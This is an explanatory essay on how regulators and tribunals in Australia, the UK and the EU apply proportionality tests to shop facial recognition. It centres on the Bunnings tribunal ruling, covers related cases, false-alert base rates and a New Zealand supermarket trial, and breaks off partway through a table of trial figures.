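# Proportionality in privacy rulings on shop facial recognition, and its use for reviewing other AI systems before deployment

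## How shop facial recognition works and the legal test it faces

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a string of numbers, called a template, and compares it with stored templates. Some shops use it at the entrance, where a camera films everyone who comes in. The software checks each face against a watchlist of people the shop wants to be alerted to, such as those who have stolen from it or threatened its staff. Very few of the people filmed are on the watchlist.

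Privacy law in Australia, the UK and the European Union gives face templates extra protection, and regulators there have had to decide whether a shop may scan all its visitors to find a few. They have mostly used a proportionality test with four questions: what problem the system addresses, whether it helps, whether something less intrusive would do, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion that remains. In 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, found that the hardware chain Bunnings had broken the law by scanning customers without their consent. On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider her decisions, applied the same test and overturned that finding.

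The cases are also relevant outside retail, because in each one an official had to decide whether a particular AI system should have been running at all. Anyone who reviews other AI systems before launch faces much the same decision.

### From the door to the alert

Bunnings ran its system in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), where Kind serves, counts 63 stores in its summary, *Bunnings determination*, while some law firms count 62.

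When a customer walked into one of those stores, a CCTV camera at the entrance filmed them and the store's server broke the footage into still images. According to *Bunnings' use of facial recognition technology found to breach the Privacy Act*, an account by the Australian law firm Gadens, the server then put each still through a Gabor filter, which detects edges and textures, to work out whether it contained a face. If it did, the software measured points on the face and computed a "vector set", which is the template.

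A template is like a position on a map with many dimensions. The software should place photographs of the same person closer together than photographs of different people, so it compares faces by measuring the distance between their templates. Any pair closer than a chosen cut-off counts as a match, which means a match shows a degree of similarity and never certainty. A looser cut-off flags more innocent strangers (false positives), while a stricter one misses more people on the watchlist (false negatives).

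The server compared the paint buyer's template with those on Bunnings' watchlist. The list held a few hundred people, with images from the chain's own CCTV and from state police, according to Pinsent Masons' *Australian tribunal decision helps shape how businesses use facial recognition technology*. Bunnings added people for violence or threats, organised theft across several stores, or serious theft, or because it had banned them for their behaviour. Gadens reports that suspicion of violence or organised theft was enough for Bunnings to list someone.

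If a shopper was not on the list, the server deleted her template, which took 4.17 milliseconds on average, according to *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. If she was on the list, a small group of staff received an alert. They checked the match before acting on it, and could then call the police or make her leave. Her only sign of any of this might have been a notice at the entrance. The most explicit version of the notice, which appeared late in the rollout, told customers that video surveillance "may include facial recognition", according to Tresidder and Wight's *Can You Lawfully Use Facial Recognition?*

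Bunnings' system was designed to delete data within milliseconds, but other shops have designed theirs differently. Kind (2025), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, examined the system that the discount chain Kmart piloted in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022, mainly to catch people claiming fraudulent refunds. Kmart's cameras took five or six images of each customer at the entrance, and another five or six if the customer went to the returns counter. The software selected the best image from each place and took one to two seconds to compute a template.

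The system then compared the template from the returns counter with two databases. The "Enrolment Database", which the 28 stores shared, was an ordinary watchlist of people whom Kmart suspected of refund fraud, and a match notified the staff member at the counter. The "History Database" held the face of every person who had entered that store or come to its returns counter. A match there let staff pull up footage of the customer walking in, which they did only if the customer wanted a refund and something looked wrong, such as a missing receipt.

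Kmart had to keep everyone's template for some time after they walked in to make that second comparison possible. The public version of Kind's decision redacts how long, but records that Kmart changed the period in April 2022. So "deletion if there is no match" can mean deletion within a few milliseconds or a good deal later, depending on what the shop wants the data for.

Facewatch, a British company, sells live facial recognition to many businesses, which share a national watchlist. ICO (2023), a letter to the company from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, describes how a subscriber receives an alert about a person whom a different organisation has uploaded. Someone accused in one shop can therefore trigger an alert in another shop they have never visited before.

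### One face against many

Most people know facial recognition from unlocking a phone, which is a much narrower operation than a shop's. The phone compares whoever is looking at the screen with a single stored template, its owner's. Engineers and regulators call this one-to-one matching, or verification. The owner set it up, knows when it happens, and can type a passcode instead.

A shop's system does one-to-many matching, or identification. It compares the face of someone who has not claimed an identity with every face on a watchlist. ICO's *The use of live facial recognition technology in public places* (2021) stresses that such a system captures everyone within range of the camera, often without their awareness and with little choice. It also cites the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Bridges*, a case about police use of the technology in South Wales. The judges contrasted face scanning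 with fingerprinting because police can collect face data on a mass scale without people's cooperation or knowledge.

The effect of an error rate also depends on the number of comparisons. Suppose a shop has 300 people on its watchlist and 2,000 visitors a day (invented figures, though 300 is in the range of Bunnings' list). The software makes 600,000 comparisons a day. If it wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, the shop gets about four false alerts a week. A phone with the same error rate would unlock for one stranger in a million. This is one reason shops have staff check each match, and why the same software can work very well for one purpose and cause problems in another.

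The template itself is sensitive because a person can't replace their face as they would a stolen bank card, and a template taken in one place can identify the same person in another. The ICO adds that face data can be used to guess age, sex or ethnicity. The actual risk in a given shop depends on the system's design. In the Bunnings case, both sides before the tribunal agreed that nobody could rebuild a picture of a face from the data held briefly in the server's memory.

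### The four questions

The proportionality test is easier to understand with an example that doesn't involve facial recognition. A public library is losing books, and its director proposes that a guard search every visitor's bag at the exit.

The first question is whether stopping book theft is a legitimate aim for a library, and what exactly the problem is. The answers to the later questions can depend on whether the director writes down "books go missing" or "somebody is stealing the rare atlases". The second question is suitability, meaning whether searching bags would help in practice. Searches do little if most of the missing books leave under coats, or were never on the shelf because of a cataloguing mistake. The third question is whether a less intrusive alternative would work. Magnetic tags and a gate at the door might catch the same thieves without opening anyone's bag. The last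 step, if the tags don't work and the searches do, is to weigh the gain against the remaining intrusion. Saving forty paperbacks a year may not justify opening five hundred bags a day, while saving a collection of irreplaceable manuscripts might.

In the strict form of the test, a measure has to pass all four parts, and doing well on one does not make up for failing another. For example, a highly effective search is still unjustified if tags would have been enough.

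Courts developed the proportionality test for governments long before anyone applied it to shops. Prussian administrative judges reviewed police measures in a similar way in the nineteenth century. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court then made proportionality a general limit on laws that restrict basic rights. In an early landmark case in 1958, it struck down a Bavarian rule restricting new pharmacies, finding that milder rules could protect public health. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a case about the seizure of a book for schoolchildren, that a restriction on free expression must be proportionate to its legitimate aim. It has since applied similar reasoning to the right to private life.

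Canada's Supreme Court gave the test its best-known step-by-step form in *R v Oakes* (1986). Canadian law presumed that anyone caught with an illegal drug meant to sell it, unless the accused proved otherwise. The judges accepted that fighting drug trafficking was important enough to justify limiting a right, but they struck the rule down because having a small amount of a drug is no evidence of an intention to sell it. In the terms above, the rule had a proper aim but was not suitable for achieving it.

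Privacy regulators ask private companies these questions by applying the wording of data protection statutes, especially the word "necessary". ICO's *Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) and surveillance* says an organisation should be able to explain why it needs facial recognition, why it ruled out less intrusive options, how likely the system is to meet its objectives and how it has measured effectiveness. OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), the Australian regulator's guide for shops, says a business must consider suitability, alternatives and proportionality (weighing the gain against the intrusion) before it can reasonably believe that scanning is necessary. The guide has no separate heading for the aim, but a business must settle its aim before it can judge whether a system is suitable. The outcomes of the Australian cases depended on what "necessary" means and whose opinion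 of it counts.

### The legal gate in each place

A shop needs a legal ground for handling face templates before it can rely on its system being proportionate, and the possible grounds differ.

Australia's Privacy Act 1988 has no rule specifically about facial recognition, but it classes biometric templates, and face images used for automated identification, as "sensitive information". An organisation may collect sensitive information only if the person consents and the collection is reasonably necessary for what the organisation does, or if a listed exception applies. Consent must be informed, voluntary, current and specific, and the person must have the capacity to give it. According to the OAIC guide, a sign at the door is not enough in most cases, and consent is more feasible for businesses that deal with customers in advance, through bookings or memberships. Ordinary shops have no such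 contact with customers before they enter.

That leaves the exceptions. One covers collection that a law requires or authorises. In South Australia, for example, venues licensed for more than 30 gaming machines must run facial recognition to keep out people barred from gambling. The exceptions that matter to shops are the "permitted general situations", of which the Act has seven. Two are relevant:

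- The shop reasonably believes that the collection is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety, or to public health or safety, and getting consent is unreasonable or impracticable.
- The shop has reason to suspect unlawful activity or serious misconduct connected with its business, and reasonably believes that the collection is necessary for it to take appropriate action.

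"Reasonable belief" means that the shop needs objective grounds for thinking the system necessary. A sincere hunch is not enough, but the shop does not have to prove that it was right. Kmart relied on the exception for unlawful activity. Bunnings invoked both exceptions but relied mainly on the one for unlawful activity.

Bunnings also tried to avoid the legal test altogether by arguing that holding a shopper's data in a server's working memory for a few milliseconds did not amount to collecting it. The tribunal disagreed, finding that collection has no minimum duration. This part of the 2026 decision went most firmly against retailers, because it means the Act protects every scanned customer, however quickly their data is deleted.

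In the EU and the UK, a shop using facial recognition must meet two requirements of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for handling any personal data. For a shop this will usually be "legitimate interests", which already involves weighing the company's interest against the rights of the people in its data. Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data, which includes biometric data used to identify people, unless one of its exceptions applies.

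Explicit consent is one of the Article 9 exceptions, and the ICO uses the example of a gym to show its limits. If members can enter only by face scan, their consent is not valid, because they cannot refuse and still get in. If they can use a membership card instead, the gym can rely on the consent of those who choose the scanner. Customers have no such alternative when a camera covers a shop's only entrance.

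Another exception covers processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but it needs a basis in EU or national legislation, so Article 9 can permit more in one country than in another. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lists preventing or detecting unlawful acts as a qualifying purpose, and the ICO accepted in its letter to Facewatch that the law has "legal gateways" for using biometric data for that purpose. In Spain, the supermarket chain Mercadona had run a facial recognition system in 48 shops. The data protection agency, the AEPD, found that Mercadona could not rely on any of the Article 9 grounds, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton.

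A company can also fail both requirements. Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres in the UK, scanned the faces and fingerprints of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites to record their attendance. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *ICO's Serco enforcement for biometric data use*, Serco had established neither a lawful basis nor a separate condition for handling biometric data. The case involved staff rather than shoppers, but it is a useful comparison because it is easy to think of other ways to record attendance.

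### What the regulators issue

The decisions differ in legal force, and it is worth knowing how much weight each will bear.

In Australia, the Privacy Commissioner investigates whether an organisation has interfered with people's privacy and then issues a determination, which is a reasoned decision with orders attached. In a typical example, Kind ordered Kmart not to repeat the conduct, to publish an apology and an account of what the system did, and to keep the remaining data for twelve months after publishing that account and then destroy it. Her determinations against Bunnings and Kmart imposed no fine.

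A company that objects to the Commissioner's decision can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considers the matter afresh. On that review, Bunnings won on consent, but the tribunal upheld the findings that it had given customers inadequate notice, had left facial recognition out of its privacy policy and had not properly assessed the risks beforehand. The tribunal also designated its ruling a guidance decision, so its non-judicial members must take it into account in similar cases. Kind did not appeal. In OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she urged retailers to treat the outcome as a case study and not as a "green light". Kmart's challenge was still before the tribunal in late July 2026, so her determination against it may not be final.

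European authorities can fine organisations or order them to stop processing data. The AEPD fined Mercadona €3.15 million, reduced to €2.52 million because the company paid voluntarily. In November 2025 it fined Spain's airport operator, AENA, €10,043,002 over a biometric boarding programme. The official gazette, BOE (2026), records a breach of Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires an impact assessment, a documented study of a system's risks and justification, before high-risk processing begins. The agency also suspended the processing until AENA completes a proper assessment, according to Murcia Today's *Spanish airport authority fined €10 million for using facial recognition scanners*. AENA (2025) called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court. In the UK, the ICO issued Serco an enforcement notice, which is an order to stop, instead of a fine.

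The Facewatch case ended with only a letter telling the company that the ICO considered the matter closed. The ICO had concluded in February 2022 that Facewatch was breaching several parts of data protection law. Facewatch made changes and promised more, and in March 2023 the ICO decided against regulatory action. The letter sets no precedent, and most of what Facewatch agreed to do is redacted in the public copy. Bonner (2023), writing as the ICO's deputy commissioner, named some of the changes and cautioned that the decision was not a blanket approval of the company or the technology. The decision does not establish that shop facial recognition is lawful in the UK, but it did let one such system keep operating.

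| Case | Year | Body | Purpose of the system | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercadona | 2021 | AEPD (Spain) | Detect people with convictions or restraining orders linked to its stores | Unlawful; €3.15 million fine, cut to €2.52 million |
| Facewatch | 2023 | ICO (UK) | Alert shops to suspected offenders on a shared watchlist | Closed without regulatory action, after changes by the company |
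| Serco Leisure | 2024 | ICO (UK) | Monitor staff attendance | Enforcement notices: stop |
| Bunnings | 2024 | Privacy Commissioner (Australia) | Identify people linked to earlier violence or theft | Collection without consent unlawful; notice, policy and governance breaches |
| Bunnings | 2026 | Administrative Review Tribunal (Australia) | As above | Collection finding overturned; the other breaches upheld |
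| Kmart | 2025 | Privacy Commissioner (Australia) | Detect and prevent refund fraud | Collection without consent unlawful; notice and policy breaches; under review in July 2026 |
| AENA | 2025 | AEPD (Spain) | Biometric boarding at airports | €10,043,002 fine for lack of a valid impact assessment; processing suspended |

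## Defining the aim and the standard of belief: the Bunnings case

Kind ruled against Bunnings in 2024 and the tribunal ruled in its favour in 2026, though both applied the same test to the same system. The OAIC noted on the day of the tribunal's ruling that the tribunal had affirmed her three factors of suitability, alternatives and proportionality. The outcomes differed mainly because, before reaching those factors, Kind and the tribunal disagreed about what problem Bunnings was trying to solve and how sure it had to be that it needed facial recognition to solve it.

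### From one store to the tribunal

Bunnings started the trial in one store in November 2018. After two months it extended the trial to 62 stores that it considered high risk, according to *To scan or not to scan*, a note on the decision by the law firm Pointon Partners. Bunnings itself counts 63 stores, possibly because it includes the first one. The selection matters because the tribunal was judging stores with unusually bad problems, not the whole chain.

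The case began in 2022, when the Australian consumer group CHOICE investigated the country's 25 largest retailers and reported that Bunnings and Kmart were using facial recognition. The OAIC opened investigations into both companies on 12 July (OAIC, 2022). Bunnings paused its use of the technology during the investigation, but its managing director, Mike Schneider, defended the practice. CHOICE reported him as saying that the company banned customers who pulled weapons or threw punches, and that "a ban isn't effective if it's hard to enforce".

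Kind made her determination on 29 October 2024, according to Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act*, and the OAIC published it on 19 November. She found that Bunnings had probably scanned hundreds of thousands of people. DLA Piper's *Australia in-store facial recognition tech breached Privacy Act* (2024) quotes her describing facial recognition as "the most intrusive option". She accepted that it could reduce violence and theft, but thought it interfered too much with the privacy of everyone else who entered the stores. She ordered Bunnings not to repeat the conduct, to publish a statement about it, and, after one year, to destroy the data it still held.

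Bunnings responded by releasing a montage of CCTV footage showing attacks on its staff, and applied to the tribunal. The hearing took place in October 2025 and the decision, cited as ARTA 130 of 2026, followed on 4 February. (A July 2026 release, OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, puts the ruling in March. That was the month in which Kind announced that she had not appealed, on the 5th according to Digital Policy Alert's *Privacy Commissioner issued statement on Administrative Tribunal's decision*.)

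### What counted as the problem

The first part of the exception for unlawful activity requires a reason to suspect wrongdoing, which the tribunal called a "relatively low bar". Bunnings easily met it. Kind had already accepted that Bunnings could reasonably suspect crime in its stores, and the tribunal was satisfied that Bunnings actually knew about the crime (Black and O'Grady 2026, *Balancing privacy and surveillance in commercial settings*).

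The second part concerns what is necessary for "appropriate action in relation to the matter". The Act does not specify how broadly to describe "the matter". KWM report that Kind wanted it to cover all retail crime in Bunnings stores, including crime by first-time offenders. Facial recognition can't help with such offenders, because a shop can't put someone on a watchlist before it knows about them. Bunnings said the matter was repeat offending by people it already knew about, and the tribunal agreed.

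How effective a system appears depends on how the matter is defined. Suppose a store has 100 thefts and assaults in a year, people on the watchlist commit 30 of them, and the system never misses a face. If the matter is all retail crime, the system can affect at most 30 of the 100 incidents, and a reviewer may well conclude that it leaves most of the problem unaddressed. If the matter is repeat offending by known people, the same system can affect all 30 incidents.

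The choice of description also affects how alternatives compare with facial recognition. Under the broad description, more guards or better staff training compare well, because all 100 incidents count and these measures might prevent some of them. Under the narrow description they look weaker, because a guard who has never seen a particular thief won't recognise him.

Bunnings had some basis for describing its aim narrowly. It designed the watchlist around people with a history, and Schneider said in 2022, before any ruling, that the purpose was to enforce bans, so the aim was not invented for the hearing. After losing in 2024, the company again described the threat as coming from "a small number of known and repeat offenders", as iTnews' *Bunnings breached Australian privacy laws with facial recognition tech* reported. A record from before the launch would have strengthened the case for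 this aim, but both sides agreed that Bunnings had never done a written privacy impact assessment, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

Kind's broader description also has some merit. A cashier threatened by a stranger is no better off if the stranger has no record. The tribunal itself acknowledged that the system could identify only a relatively small proportion of all offenders.

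But offenders do not all cause the same amount of harm. Otago Daily Times' *Crime 'entitled' Bunnings to snag shoppers' facial data* reported Bunnings' calculation that the top 10% of offenders accounted for at least 66% of theft losses in an average financial year. If that is right, a system that recognises only a small share of offenders could still address most of the theft losses. However, the figure is the company's own, covers theft but not violence, and doesn't show how many of the top 10% were on the watchlist. An organised thief whom nobody has identified could cause large losses without the system recognising them.

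### How sure Bunnings had to be

The second disagreement was over the word "necessary", which Kind argued meant "essential". The tribunal preferred the definition that Bunnings relied on, under which a necessary measure has to be more than helpful, desirable or convenient but need not be indispensable. That definition comes from the guidelines that Kind's own office publishes on the Australian Privacy Principles, the core rules of the Privacy Act.

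The exception depends on the organisation's reasonable belief, not on proof. A belief can be reasonable on the information available at the time even if it later proves wrong.

The standard is still demanding. In its July 2026 guide, the OAIC explains that the facts must be enough to lead a reasonable person to the same belief, drawing on *George v Rockett*, a 1990 High Court case about search warrants. The organisation must also justify its belief, so a shop that can't produce its reasons will lose.

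Kind formally applied this standard too, but the law firm Squire Patton Boggs argues that in practice she required proof. The firm says she concentrated on ways the system could fail, such as when customers wore balaclavas or face masks, and gave too little weight to Bunnings' evidence that the system had stopped people from reoffending. In its view, she took the system's limitations to mean that Bunnings could never reasonably have believed it necessary. The firm advises businesses on such matters and clearly welcomes the tribunal's approach, but the contrast it draws is consistent with the other accounts.

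The tribunal, by comparison, acknowledged differing views about whether the system was justified and said it did not have to pick the more persuasive one. It only had to decide whether Bunnings' view was "reasonably open" in the circumstances. Two organisations could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both be within the law.

It is hard to say which of the two choices changed the result more. The definition of the aim probably mattered most for the question about alternatives. The tribunal found that no other security control achieved the aim, not merely that Bunnings could reasonably have thought so. That finding would survive a stricter standard of belief, but only if the aim was dealing with known offenders. The standard of belief probably mattered more for the question of balance. People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether safer staff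 justify scanning every customer, so a rule that accepts any reasonable answer helps whoever has already acted.

### The tribunal's three findings

On suitability, the tribunal was impressed by the timing of the alerts. If staff learned that a known offender had just come in, they could watch the person or have them leave before anything happened. According to the OAIC's summary, removing people early led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them after a theft or a threat. The system also made staff feel safer, and the human check on each match dealt adequately with the risk of acting on a false one. Bunnings had shown that the system produced a significant number of matches and alerts, which is good evidence that it could recognise people but weaker evidence that it reduced crime. The conclusion on suitability therefore depends heavily on the finding about early removal.

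The tribunal found the system suitable "in conjunction with the other security controls" (quoted by Pointon Partners), so it did not credit facial recognition alone with all of this.

When it considered alternatives to facial recognition technology (FRT), the tribunal relied heavily on the features of Bunnings stores. They are very large, have several entrances and exits, and let customers drive into some areas. They also sell axes, screwdrivers and drills, which an angry customer could use as weapons. The tribunal called this security environment "significantly different from that of most other retailers". Security experts had assessed the other controls available to Bunnings and thought none of them likely to identify repeat offenders effectively and consistently. The tribunal concluded that nothing else could "identify repeat offenders in the way that FRT did".

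That last phrase is the weakest point in the reasoning. If the desired outcome is fewer assaults by repeat offenders, then other measures can be compared with facial recognition, even if they prove less effective. If the outcome is identifying those people as they enter, the comparison is nearly decided in advance, because few things other than a face scanner can recognise faces at a busy entrance. The tribunal's sentence also mentions monitoring offenders and preventing further crime, so the tribunal did consider the real goal. But the experts' assessment was also about identification.

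The OAIC seems alert to this in its guide. It tells businesses that they have to consider whether less intrusive methods could work in practice towards the same end, not whether some other system would be equally effective or produce "strictly like-for-like outcomes". Its examples include covert security guards, good CCTV coverage and court orders that keep known offenders out. For this test it cites paragraph 161 of the tribunal's decision, in which the tribunal found that less intrusive methods could not achieve the same outcome. The guide's version is a reasonable reading of the law, though somewhat harder on retailers than the paragraph it cites.

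In weighing proportionality, the tribunal accepted that facial recognition "involves a significant intrusion into the privacy of individuals". The watchlist held a few hundred people and Bunnings probably scanned hundreds of thousands, so it may have scanned about a thousand customers for each person it was looking for. This ratio was close to decisive for Kind. Clayton Utz's *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology* summarises her view that the system interfered disproportionately with the privacy of everyone who entered, not just high-risk individuals.

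The tribunal weighed that against the scale of the harm. Bunnings' records showed organised theft and serious abuse by repeat offenders, and staff in a store faced threatening or abusive behaviour at least every two to three days. Alexander MacDonald, the company's national investigations and security manager, described threatening situations to the tribunal as "the worst it has ever been". The tribunal then considered how much the scan affected an ordinary shopper's privacy, and decided that features such as near-instant deletion limited the impact enough for the benefits to justify it.

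### What Bunnings still got wrong

Bunnings won on consent, but it still had to tell people what it was doing. An organisation that relies on an exception must take reasonable steps to notify everyone whose data it collects, including shoppers whose faces produce no match. Bunnings' first entrance sign mentioned only video surveillance. The later sign added that this "may include facial recognition", but the company's privacy poster did not mention facial recognition.

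The tribunal found all of it inadequate. In a passage that National Law Review quotes, it said the word "may" in the later sign did not "positively convey" that Bunnings was collecting sensitive information through such a system. The sign also left out the purpose of the scanning and the main consequences of not collecting the information. The tribunal considered the small chance of a false match a further reason to warn people, even with staff checking the alerts.

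In its defence, Bunnings argued that detailed signs were impracticable in stores with several entrances, cars coming in, and customers with very different reading levels. The tribunal thought it should have done more anyway. Bunnings also said that mentioning facial recognition in its written privacy policy would give its tactics away to offenders. The tribunal replied that advance warning can deter them. This seems right for a company whose stated aim was to keep known offenders out, since someone who expects to be recognised at the door has a good reason to stay away.

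Squire Patton Boggs regard these breaches as the easy part of the case, saying Kind was right "about things that are not controversial". That may be true for a retailer, since better signs are cheap, but the notice matters more to shoppers than this suggests. Once an exception removes the need for consent, the sign at the door is the only thing that lets customers decide to shop elsewhere.

### The objections to the ruling, and the replies

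A narrow aim can make almost any tool look necessary. In the earlier library example, the director wants a guard to search bags. If she describes the problem as "books go missing", magnetic tags are an obvious alternative. If she describes it as "people who have stolen before keep getting back to the shelves", tags no longer seem to solve it, because they can't identify people. She could keep narrowing the aim until only her preferred tool met it.

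The tribunal didn't go that far. Repeat offending is a real problem, and a shop can describe it without mentioning cameras. But the first three questions of the test don't stop a company from choosing its aim with the tool in mind, and the tribunal's findings on alternatives show how easily the description of the aim can come to include the tool.

Narrowing the aim makes it easier to show that a system works and that no alternative would do, but it also shrinks the benefit that is weighed in the last step of the test. A shop that claims only to be addressing 30 incidents out of 100 can count only those 30 as a benefit, while it still scans the same number of people. The OAIC's guide similarly warns that a system effective against only "a narrower subset of targeted conduct" might not be proportionate. Kind's broad view of the problem therefore remains part of the regulator's thinking, but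 at the end of the test instead of the beginning. Bunnings passed that last step because the people it was targeting apparently caused a large share of its losses and some very frightening incidents. A shop whose known offenders account for a small part of a modest problem would have much more trouble, at least if the tribunal does the weighing seriously.

Others object to the deference. Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, argues that the ruling makes the collection of face data depend on "the needs and beliefs" of the company collecting it, rather than on the choice of the people affected. Companies will need only a "risk-management narrative based on personal statements", she writes, and the same reasoning could be used for workplaces and schools. Consent would still be in the Act but would rarely affect the outcome.

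Some of this is too strong. The tribunal had company records and the views of security experts as well as personal statements. Vladimirova takes the exception to be the one for serious threats to life, health or safety, and contrasts the Bunnings case with official guidance that gives an outbreak of infectious disease as an example. The law firms' accounts show that the tribunal's finding rested on the exception for unlawful activity, where stopping thieves is a much less surprising use. The deference also comes largely from Parliament, which wrote "reasonably believes" into the Act, and the tribunal could hardly have ignored those words.

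Her argument about whose judgement the test relies on is stronger. A retailer is well placed to form a view about crime in its own stores, and there is a decent case for giving that view some latitude. It is much less well placed to decide what a stranger's privacy is worth, because it benefits from the scan while the stranger loses privacy. The "reasonably open" approach gives the company latitude on both. Deferring to Bunnings on the facts about theft and violence, but reviewing how it weighed them against privacy more strictly, might have answered much of the criticism without changing the wording of the test.

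Campaigners have gone further. Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) that no use of facial recognition in public places is responsible, and that shops could easily repurpose it to monitor their own employees. John Pane, who chairs Electronic Frontiers Australia, complained that the technology treats every customer as a suspect. He also said that Bunnings already has cameras, which are "effectively the same thing" and good for investigating crime but not for preventing it. This last argument is weak, because an ordinary camera can't tell staff that a banned person has just walked in, which is what the tribunal found useful. Pane also says that creating a template of someone's face differs from filming them, which contradicts his claim that facial recognition is effectively the same as CCTV.

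The main reply to all the critics is that the facts were unusual and the bar remains high. In her March statement, published by the OAIC, Kind wrote that the decision "confirms a high bar" for facial recognition in Australia and that retailers need a detailed risk assessment specific to their own circumstances. The ruling's formal reach is also limited, since KWM explain that a tribunal decision in a similar case is not invalid just because the members failed to take the ruling into account.

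Under the OAIC's fairly strict guide, scanning everyone may be proportionate where there is evidence of significant theft and violence by repeat offenders and the system will reduce it. It would not be proportionate for less serious conduct that is neither violent nor repeated. The guide is the regulator's interpretation, and the tribunal has already overruled the regulator once on this subject.

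It is debatable how unusual the facts of the Bunnings case were. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, which encourages its clients to consider the technology, points to open-air markets, which can cover several hectares, admit vehicles, and have stallholders who handle potential weapons all day. The comparison is harder to make for supermarkets, which sell knives but don't let customers drive in. Nevertheless, *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (Hawkesbury Gazette, 2026) reports that Coles and Woolworths, Australia's two largest supermarket chains, were running trials of facial recognition by September 2026. It also reports warnings about a gradual expansion of mass surveillance.

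On 1 December 2026, Bunnings announced that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, well beyond those the tribunal considered. The rollout will start in South Australia in February 2027 and reach Victoria in the middle of that year. Bunnings will delete non-matches within two seconds, whereas the trial system took about four thousandths of a second on average. Two seconds is still short, but the tribunal gave real weight to how quickly the trial system deleted non-matches.

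Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events across its Australian stores in 2025–26. The tribunal heard of a rate of one incident every two to three days, or about 120 to 180 a year for a single store. At that rate, between 45 and 67 stores would account for the whole national total, and Bunnings has many more stores than that. Either the two counts measure different things or the typical store has considerably fewer incidents than those in the trial. If the typical store does have fewer incidents, the evidence that justified scanning in 62 high-risk stores would not automatically justify it in the rest. The OAIC's guide tells chains to consider the safety and threat profile of each store, and to assess separately any that differ in ways that matter. Bunnings told the OAIC about the rollout, but a spokesperson for the regulator said the OAIC had played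 no part in "endorsing or approving" the plans.

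## Suitability: what counts as evidence that the system works

Bunnings' system produced a significant number of matches, but a shop could get many matches and still have as much crime as before. For a system to be suitable, the software has to match faces accurately, most alerts have to be correct and reach staff while the person is still in the shop, and what staff do next has to reduce the harm that the shop bought the system to reduce. An accuracy figure covers only the first of these requirements, though people often present it as if it showed whether crime fell.

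Australia's "reasonable belief" standard doesn't require proof, but accurate face recognition is not in itself a reason to believe that fewer staff will get hurt.

### Why an accurate system can still raise many false alarms

Suppose a chain's stores record one million entries, 100 of them by people on the watchlist. If the software recognises listed people 90% of the time and raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 other entries, it will produce 90 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

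Staff would get 90 true alerts from the 100 entries by listed people and about 100 false ones from the other 999,900 entries. So slightly more than half of the alerts would point to an innocent customer, even though the software handled 99.99% of innocent customers correctly. This happens because listed people are so rare, with almost 10,000 entries by other people for each entry by a listed person. Statisticians call the share of listed people among everyone scanned the base rate.

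If the false-alert rate were ten times lower, at one in 100,000, there would be about 10 false alerts against the same 90 true ones, so nine alerts in ten would be right. In practice the shop would probably lose some true alerts too, because a stricter cut-off misses more listed people.

Deterring people on the watchlist can increase the share of alerts that are wrong. If they hear about the cameras and come in only 10 times instead of 100, the improved software would produce 9 true alerts and still about 10 false ones. The shop would be safer, but about half of its alerts would be wrong again.

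The same calculation applies to police use. Guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, suggests that in most live operations no more than one in 1,000 scanned people who are not on the watchlist should trigger a false alert. In the example above, that rate would produce about 1,000 false alerts for 90 true ones. The guidance also notes that the number of false alerts depends heavily on how many people are scanned and less on the size of the watchlist.

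Suppliers' accuracy claims are hard to interpret, and of little use, unless it is clear what the percentage is a percentage of. Carroll (2026), in *Shoppers Falsely Accused of Stealing by Stores Using AI Facial Recognition Tech*, reports that Facewatch claims 99.98% accuracy and sent businesses more than 50,000 alerts in April 2026. If the claim means that 99.98% of alerts identify the right person, about 10 of those alerts were wrong. If it means that 99.98% of innocent visitors pass without an alert, there would be 200 false alerts for every million innocent visitors, and a national network of shops has many millions of visitors.

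### The New Zealand supermarket trial

The best public evidence on whether shop facial recognition works comes from New Zealand. Foodstuffs North Island, a co-operative of about 320 stores, had used the technology since at least 2018. *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial* (O'Shea, 2024) recounts that the consumer group Consumer NZ found it in 29 stores in 2022. The privacy regulator then asked whether Foodstuffs had tracked whether the system kept people safe, and apparently Foodstuffs had not. The Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended a proper trial, which he monitored and reported on in June 2025.

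The trial ran from 8 February to 7 September 2024 in 25 supermarkets. Foodstuffs turned the system on in four groups of stores, the last on 8 March according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Terms of reference*, so all 25 used it for the final six months. The plan was to compare them with a similar number of control stores that had no facial recognition. Scarlatti, an analytics firm that Foodstuffs paid, evaluated the results.

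Foodstuffs' aim was close to the one the Australian tribunal accepted from Bunnings, which was to prevent further harm by people who had already caused it. Each store kept its own watchlist and did not share it. Two trained staff members had to confirm a match before anyone acted on it.

The scan and alert figures below come from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025), a summary of the inquiry's findings. The figures for approaches come from *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use*, Foodstuffs North Island's release on Scarlatti's evaluation.

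| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned, including repeat scans of the same person | 225,972,004 |
| Alerts | 1,742 |
| Alerts that staff confirmed as matches | 1,208 |
| Alerts that led staff to approach someone | about 870 |
| People whom staff approached by mistake | 9 |
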